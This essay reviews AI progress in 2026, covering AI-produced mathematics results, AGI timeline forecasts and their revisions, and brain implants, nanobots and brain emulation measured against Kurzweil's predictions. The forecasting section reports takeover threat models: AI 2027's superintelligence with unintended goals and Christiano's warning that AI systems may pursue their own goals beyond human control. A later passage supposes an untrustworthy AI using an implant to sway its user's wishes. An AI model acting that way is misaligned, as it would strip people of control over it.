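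AI research has slow steps of its own. Tadepalli's model includes a formula for the most that research could speed up if AI did a certain share of the tasks with unlimited compute and people did the rest. With Tadepalli's value for how well one task can replace another, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 1.4-fold when it can do 12%, which is the share of Google's code changes that needed no help from people. Code changes aren't the same as research tasks, but the comparison helps show how AI could write most of the code without any obvious acceleration. The limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last tasks, so a company could see little change for years and a great deal soon afterwards.

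### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics has already changed abruptly. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers included proof code that a computer can check. Kahn describes mathematicians as profoundly shaken and says some questioned whether there was any point in continuing to work.

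More results followed within weeks. In November, mathematicians obtained a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution was a much-sought efficient method for linear programming, which planners use to allocate limited resources. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its own model that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Because two companies reached such results within two months, the cause is more likely a level of ability both had attained than a technique unique to one of them.

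Measured AI ability had been rising for years before October 2026. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five. OpenAI's loss fell over a series of models before reaching 0.76. Neither the Olympiad results nor the loss figures show a jump in October 2026 that would explain hundreds of research results in one day.

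Gradual progress in AI can still produce sudden results, because a proof with a single fatal error is worth little. If a proof needs 50 steps and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes the proof about one time in 200. At 95% per step it succeeds about one time in 13, and at 98% more than one time in three. A test of single steps would show gradual improvement, while the number of finished proofs would rise sharply from almost none.

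The large number of results in October also reflects a backlog of problems that had built up over decades. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave its model about 4,000 of them, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on about 9%. Once a model has solved the problems it can, running it again yields much less, and further progress needs a better model or a new approach. OpenAI also published all the results together. For both reasons, a monthly count of results would make progress look more explosive than the underlying gain in ability.

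This is still a problem for anyone who expects gradual progress to give plenty of warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster could have extended the curve correctly to 0.76 without learning that mathematical ability would change there. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but the curve does not show which ones.

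Mathematics also has unusually few slow steps, since a computer can check some proofs within minutes. Abrupt change in mathematics is therefore a better guide to other work with quick, reliable checks, including parts of AI research, than to medicine or manufacturing.

### New firms and other economic signs

Stripe's declaration that the singularity began on 1 January was based on business data, some of which the company later gave to Kahn. Incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies in Delaware, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, the largest jump in its history. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

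The last figure matters most because if AI agents were only making it easier to fill in forms, Stripe would see many more firms that sell almost nothing, and the median would probably fall. But Stripe's customers are not representative of the economy. Many sell software or AI services, so a boom in that industry would raise all three numbers even if nothing changed elsewhere. Stripe could also be winning customers from competitors or attracting more established businesses.

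National data show a smaller change. Kahn cites the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which analyzed Census Bureau figures and found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents that let one person do work that used to require employees. This is plausible because it explains why only one-person firms increased. But people also set up one-person firms when they lose their jobs or when their employers prefer to hire them as contractors, which would raise the count without any new productive activity.

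To separate these explanations, economists would need to know who founded the new firms, what they did before and how many of the firms survive. Even if AI explains the whole increase, its effect on output may be small. For example, if one-person firms make 4% of all sales, a 20% increase in their number would add 0.8% to total sales, assuming the new firms sell as much as the old ones and take no customers from other businesses.

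## Forecasts by AI researchers and professional forecasters

Forecasts of when AI will match the best human experts run from 2027 to the middle of the century. The spread is partly due to different definitions and partly due to when the forecasts were made, since most people who have revised theirs since 2023 now expect an earlier date. The biggest remaining disagreement is about takeoff, meaning how quickly AI will improve once it does AI research. Some forecasters think this research will speed up enormously with the chips companies already have, while others expect the speedup to run into limits much sooner.

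### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put that date at 2060. Although the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, the researchers gave their answers in 2023, before reasoning models and useful coding agents existed.

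The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116. This is hard to reconcile with their date of 2047 for machines that do every task better than people, because such machines could also do all the tasks in any job. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of forecasting methods for RAND, suggest that full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work. They also attribute the gap to the wording of the questions. A wording effect as large as 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled date and worked one out from whatever the question made them imagine.

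About 300 respondents also answered questions about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that it is broadly correct to argue that technological progress, including progress in AI itself, will accelerate if AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after machines first outperform them at every task, and a 60% chance after thirty years. The typical researcher therefore took the idea of an explosion seriously but expected a takeoff longer than two years, and would have found Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap reasonable.

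These answers about takeoff had barely changed since 2016, when the thirty-year figure was 50%, even though the expected arrival date moved by thirteen years between two surveys. Grace and colleagues asked these questions before AI was doing much AI research, so opinion may have changed since.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it as news arrives. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores forecasters once the outcome is known. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and had moved to about 2033 by early 2026.

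Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions with clear answers. Whether AGI has arrived has no clear answer, so the site uses a list of checkable tests instead. A system could pass those tests and still fall short of what most people mean by AGI, so the forecast date is earlier than it would be for a broader definition. Forecasters also wait years to learn whether they were right, and some have a stake in AI companies.

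Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which used a demanding definition of AGI. To count, a commercial AI system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

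The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and do not reach an even chance until the late 2050s. The experts were also forecasting when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. This makes the forecast checkable, but the panel could take years to agree after the event.

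The panel also forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans, a comparison Vinge also used for the singularity. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

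The panel considered something like Vinge's singularity unlikely within fourteen years, but the 11% chance it gave is far too high to ignore. It answered before the autumn's mathematical results, so its next estimates may be higher.

### Models built on compute and trends

A third approach is to model what AI needs and project when developers will have it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain and when someone could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses using more recent trends give a date of about 2030. They also point out that the weakest step is assuming that matching the brain's processing power would produce AGI, which nobody has shown. Estimates of that processing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the estimate can move the forecast by decades.

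Newer models forecast when AI will take over AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes one with only eight inputs. Its median prediction is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. This prediction doesn't require AI to have better research judgement than any human.

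In most of the simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. That range spans a factor of 10,000, so the model is a much better guide to when AI might take over research than to how large the resulting intelligence explosion would be.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Some forecasts are scenarios, detailed stories of how events could unfold that readers can compare with what happens. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes AI agents becoming good enough to take over AI research, which leads by the end of 2027 to a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend.

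The title of AI 2027 misled many readers about what the team expected. The scenario was faster than the team's median forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for AI that codes better than any human, although the team's model at the time gave December 2028.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its forecasts several times. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put this milestone three to five years later than the earlier model, partly because the team now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028,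 according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for the arrival of automated coding slightly earlier. Their model's takeoff also became somewhat slower, because they had started to account for the time it takes to train a new AI model.

The simplest of the team's methods in August extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, and the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was already 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would correspond to an automated coder. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

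Nobody knows the starting value well. If we use 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, and keep his other two numbers, the date becomes spring 2030. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, which would move the date to autumn 2027. But METR's experiment with experienced programmers showed that people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up.

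Kokotajlo was reassured that projections from uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons all gave similar dates. I am less reassured, because he chose the inputs for all of them. The AI Futures Project admits that its members' existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of numbers.

#### The November revision

On 10 November the group announced a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 there will be AI that is better than top experts at virtually every task.

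If both milestones may well arrive in 2027, the authors must think that this part of takeoff could last only months.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even under their fastest set of assumptions.

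To account for the surprising new figure, they kept only the runs of their model that matched it. In the median remaining run, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. A simpler projection, which extends the recent rate of progress, gave July or September.

This is a sensible way to update a model if the new figure is right. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end of that range, the filter would have kept the wrong runs. Since August the team's forecasts have also assumed that companies move as fast as technically possible. The forecasts therefore describe what could happen without a slowdown, and the team is campaigning for a slowdown.

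### Individual forecasts in November 2026

Three days after that revision, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

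His evidence includes METR's assessment and data from AI companies. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show how quickly researchers are handing work to AI, but higher spending doesn't prove that they are making discoveries faster.

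Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking profound questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept is often worth more to them than another settled conjecture. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can benefit from patiently testing ideas that neighbouring fields already have.

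I think Patel is right about what AI companies value. The comparison is weaker on checking time, since a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works in a large model. In a later discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also agreed with sceptics that a limited ability to learn holds today's models back at work.

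Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, reports a conversation between the two. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

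Erdil's two figures are compatible. If research feeds back on itself strongly, AI could reach expert level very soon. Otherwise, it will probably need many more years of new chips and data. Erdil takes the fast outcome seriously, though his median date of 2040 doesn't show this. Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between his probabilities and Erdil's isn't huge.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military.

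Christiano has given several probabilities that are easy to confuse:

- If nobody slows down, he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
- He puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
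- Over three years, he puts the chance of a takeover near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

The first two figures imply that even if such a system arrives within the year, he thinks it probably won't take over by the year's end, because his probability for a takeover is about three tenths of his probability for the capability.

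Christiano's new forecast is striking because he was also the best-known defender of a slow takeoff in 2018. The world economy has not yet begun the four-year doubling that his test for a slow takeoff requires. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by that test, but it could still be slow if businesses were slow to adopt the technology.

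### Comparing the forecasts with Kurzweil's

Kurzweil's dates look very different beside these forecasts depending on which event we compare.

| Forecaster | When made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999, repeated 2024 | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated 2024 | The singularity | about 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
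| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus | early 2026 | AI passes the site's tests for AGI | about 2033 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research | late 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
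| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best human team | 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Explosion yields AI better than any expert | about 20% before 2029 |
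| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | one in three within a year, without a slowdown |

Kurzweil's 2029 date for a machine passing his test is now later than the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, though a machine could pass the test without being able to do AI research. His 2045 date for the singularity is close to the medians from the 2023 survey and the Institute's panel, but those medians are for roughly human-level or expert-level AI, and his singularity is far beyond that. Kurzweil is therefore too early if the panel is right, and too late if Patel is right.

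Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes other events that people may be predicting when they give a "timeline", including a visible effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

Forecasters disagree substantially even when they mean the same event. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far a software intelligence explosion could go. Kokotajlo expects AI to find ways around weaknesses such as the huge amount of data that models need. Erdil thinks the evidence does not yet justify much confidence that an explosion would continue for many rounds of improvement before fizzling out.

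Sarma and colleagues identify another dispute, over whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models do not understand how the world works and cannot plan properly. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Results since then have weakened the claim that language models cannot reason through long problems, but they are weaker evidence about whether these models can learn from the physical world. A third dispute is over how quickly businesses would adopt such AI, which affects forecasts of economic change more than forecasts of what AI can do.

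### How far a forecast can be checked

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has happened at most once. Forecasting skill in other areas may not carry over. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion. They also note that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their own field.

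The RAND review defines the event in the 2023 survey inconsistently. It first describes the event as machines outperforming people at every task, but later as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it.

The review treats the general movement towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because several methods show it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also found that all five kinds of expert it examined had shortened their estimates, but it considered none of the forecasts especially reliable. The methods aren't fully independent, since forecasters read the same news and one another's work. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, so their revisions shouldn't count as separate evidence.

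Predictions about milestones before AGI are easier to check. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was by 2040 to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. A quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one of the problems in 2026.

In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic. The median expert didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. The extrapolated figure for September's best model is 26.7 hours, which would still be above eight if it were three times too high.

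The panel has therefore underestimated the pace of progress on the questions we can check. *AI 2027* has overestimated it a little. In August, the AI Futures Project calculated that progress was running at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario, but by November it thought AI's effect on the pace of research had moved five months ahead of the scenario. Together, these results are a reason to expect expert-level AI well before the panel's forecast of 2050, though they don't show whether a software explosion will follow.

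More forecasts can be tested soon. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company with making a prediction, tries to define it precisely enough to test, and judges it unlikely to come true. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

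Probabilities are harder to score. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 55% chance of an explosion before 2029 and Erdil gives 20%. If no explosion happens by then, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome 45% and Erdil 80%, so the result will favour Erdil by less than two to one. An explosion would favour Kokotajlo by nearly three to one. If governments or companies slow AI down before then, the absence of an explosion won't test Kokotajlo's prediction for a world without a slowdown.

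## Merging with machines: brain implants, brain copies and personal identity

Brain implants let a few dozen paralysed people type, speak or move a cursor by thought, but no implant makes a healthy person think faster. Nobody has built the brain nanobots that Ray Kurzweil expects, and neuroscientists think a working copy of a human brain is probably decades away. If superintelligence arrives before 2030, as some forecasters expect, it will almost certainly come before people can merge with machines deeply enough to help them keep up with it.

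### What Kurzweil, Musk and Altman hope for

Kurzweil's version is the most ambitious. He told the Guardian in 2024 that nanobots, robots the size of molecules, will enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect it to the cloud, expanding intelligence "a millionfold by 2045". He sees this as consistent with human nature. "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans," he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

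In the same interview he says that people have already put language inside a machine and this expands who we are. If talking to a chatbot counts as merging, the merger has already happened and the prediction can't fail. The claims about nanobots and the millionfold gain can be tested.

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. A year later, he argued that people must connect their brains to technology to avoid "being left behind and being effectively useless, or like a pet", according to *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026).

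Sam Altman made a similar case in a 2017 blog post, The Merge, quoted in Torres (2026), *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or "we can figure out what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.) His idea of merging ranges from becoming close friends with a chatbot to uploading our brains to the cloud, and in 2016 he told the New Yorker "I'd love that" about uploading.

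Kahn adds that Musk and Altman both see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. But merging could let a person think as fast as an AI without giving them any say over what the AI does.

### What implants can do today

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. To fit Neuralink's N1 implant, a surgeon removes a small circle of skull and a robot sews 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, into the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up signals from nearby neurons. When the patient tries to move a hand, software works out the intended movement from the signals and moves a cursor instead.

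Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive the N1 implant in January 2024. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance, who calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg, writes in *The Merge* that the implant offered him the chance to browse the web, send messages and play chess and video games by thought.

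Neuralink announced 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 in November. These are the company's own counts, but the Biomedical Research Centre at University College London Hospitals confirms seven of them in *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself. No brain implant of this kind is on sale in the United States. The head of another company in the field told Forlini that the first FDA clearance might come in three or four years.

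Neuralink's closest rival, Synchron, threads its device through a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. Synchron's chief executive told Forlini that 15 people have the device.

University researchers have produced some of the best results. In 2023 a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in a speech area of Casey Harrell's brain. Harrell has the paralysing disease ALS, and his speech is very hard to understand. Software turns his attempts to speak into words. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and produced close to two million words. He averaged 56 words a minute, a little over a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

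In another academic trial, two paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers as if on a keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

| Device | People | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | more than 30 | over 10 bits a second with a cursor; 40 words a minute |
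| Synchron Stentrode | 15 | hands-free control of phones and computers |
| UC Davis speech implant | Casey Harrell | 56 words a minute on average |
| Academic typing implant | 2 | up to 22 words a minute |

The best-documented complication is that electrodes stop working. Most of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain after the operation. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10–15% of his electrodes still worked, compared with 39% of the second patient's. Arbaugh could still use the device, because software can do a lot with a few signals, but brain surgery had given him only a small fraction of the intended connection. Opening the skull also risks bleeding and infection. The surgery may be worthwhile for someone who can't move, but a healthy person can already control a computer with a mouse.

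#### Plans that avoid surgery

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to build a brain interface that doesn't require implants in brain tissue. When it launched in January 2026 with money from OpenAI, it said it would use molecules instead of electrodes and carry signals with methods such as ultrasound.

In *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that Subsense, a Silicon Valley startup, is developing an interface based on nanoparticles that people would take in through the nose. Subsense (2026) announced that Kurzweil became its adviser on product and vision in September.

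Both companies are describing what they intend to build, and the limits of existing methods suggest how difficult that will be. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that the usual ways of measuring brain activity from outside the head can't pick out individual neurons or signals. Ultrasound can image the brain in finer detail, but it mostly tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity. A company that solved these problems would make brain interfaces far more popular, since few healthy people will have their skulls opened for convenience.

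### Would a faster link make people think faster?

In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A very fast typist hits ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so typing conveys about 10 bits a second. They found similar rates for people playing computer games and solving Rubik's cubes. The senses, by contrast, take in something like a billion bits a second.

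Neuralink measures cursor control with a grid of squares. Picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so one correct click a second is 10 bits a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), relaying a company update, gives over 10 bits a second for implant users and 8 to 10 for able-bodied people with a mouse. Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 5 bits a second by the typist's measure, though clicks and words aren't strictly comparable.

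Implants can therefore now send information roughly as fast as the hand can, and Zheng and Meister would expect progress to slow at about that speed. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

Paradromics, another implant company, reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second for its device on its *Clinical Study* page. The company tested the device in sheep, not patients. The figure measures how much information the implant can collect from a brain, but a person using it would still have to decide what to send.

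Suppose an engineer spends 50 minutes of every hour thinking and 10 minutes typing and reading. A perfect brain-computer link would eliminate the typing and reading, so the same work would take 50 minutes and the engineer would be 1.2 times as productive. If AI doubled in speed every year, it would speed up by the same factor in about three months, cancelling the engineer's gain.

Kurzweil's version of merging avoids this objection, at least in theory. In his version, the computer would work as extra brain tissue, with thinking going on in both parts at once, rather than the brain sending messages to a computer and waiting for replies. The two halves of the brain already work together in this way, through about 200 million nerve fibres. Zheng and Meister's limit applies to what people do and deliberately think about, while the rest of the brain processes far more information in parallel.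 A computer that joined in that parallel processing might add ability without having to send everything through a channel limited to 10 bits per second.

This is the best reply to the bandwidth objection, and nobody has refuted it. But it requires a far larger link. The N1 has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Engineers would also have to write signals into the brain as precisely as they read them, in regions that handle memory and reasoning. Movement is an easy place to start, because a researcher can ask a patient to try to move a finger and see which signals follow, but it is much harder to identify the signals that represent part of an idea.

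A fair test would give the same people the same AI, once through an implant and once through a keyboard, and compare how well they solve hard problems. Current trials aim instead to restore abilities that patients have lost.

Even if the extra tissue worked, the person might not be the one keeping pace. If a person's intelligence rose a millionfold while the brain stayed the same, the brain would supply about a millionth of the total, and the AI would do nearly all the thinking.

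### Merging as a means of control

A brain implant doesn't solve the hard problem of controlling an AI, which is getting it to do what people mean. People can already tell an AI what they want through a keyboard. The argument from control is that an AI that is part of a person will serve that person's wishes, but if the AI is untrustworthy, the implant also gives it a way to influence those wishes.

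Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, gave Forlini an example of a possible benefit. A future implant could detect that its user is hungry and for what, and perhaps order the food, before the user is aware of wanting anything. This might be convenient, but the user wouldn't have decided to eat. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, worries about who else would have access. An employer could see when a worker's mind wanders and, if the device also sends signals to the brain, nudge it back.

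In a more plausible version of the control argument, people may lose control of AI because they can't follow what it is doing, as mathematicians now struggle to read hundreds of new proofs. Someone with more memory and attention could check more of the AI's work. That would help if the enhancement arrived before the AI that needs checking, but an implant that reads finger movements doesn't add to its user's memory.

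### What nanobots would need

Nobody has built a nanobot of the kind Kurzweil describes. Researchers have made nanoparticles that carry drugs or respond to magnetic fields, but these particles have no computer, power supply or transmitter. The closest existing device may be a wireless sensor that Cornell University researchers described in 2025, which transmitted signals from the brains of mice for about a year. It is roughly 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, too large to fit in a brain capillary, which is less than 10 micrometres wide.

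Capillaries are a sensible route in one respect, since most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimetre of one. But a nanobot would have to travel through the capillaries, hold its position against the blood flow without blocking it, and avoid the immune system. It would also have to either detect a neuron's signals through the capillary wall or leave the capillary by crossing the blood-brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps most substances out of the brain.

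Power and communication are harder still. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. Suppose each neuron had one nanobot that drew a billionth of a watt, which is very little for something that must sense, compute and transmit. Together the nanobots would give off 86 watts, more than four times the heat of the brain. If each sent 200 bits a second, about 17 trillion bits a second would have to leave the skull, equal to the capacity of well over a thousand fast home internet connections.

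A design might work with far fewer nanobots, or switch most of them off at any given moment. These figures suggest that the idea needs several inventions nobody has made, though they don't prove it impossible. Kurzweil expects it to start working in the 2030s. He could reasonably answer that superhuman AI will design the nanobots, but then the merger would come after the AI it was supposed to help people keep up with.

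### How much of a brain anyone has copied

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to match what a brain does, while an emulation has to do so through the same internal processes. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

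To map a brain's wiring, researchers treat the dead brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The table shows the progress so far. Most of its data come from the report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Best models |
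|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | all, in about ten individuals | basic movements in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all | whole brain; predicts some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | whole cortex, with estimated wiring |
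| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | every neuron in simplified form, with estimated wiring |

The human piece is a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 16,000 identified cells. People had fully checked 104 of them.

A wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published the roundworm's in 1986, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopes reveal little about the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can get that missing information by recording a living brain, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm.

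*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that a model based on a wiring map of a fly's brain and nerve cord produced behaviour without any training. This is evidence that wiring alone accounts for some behaviour in insects.

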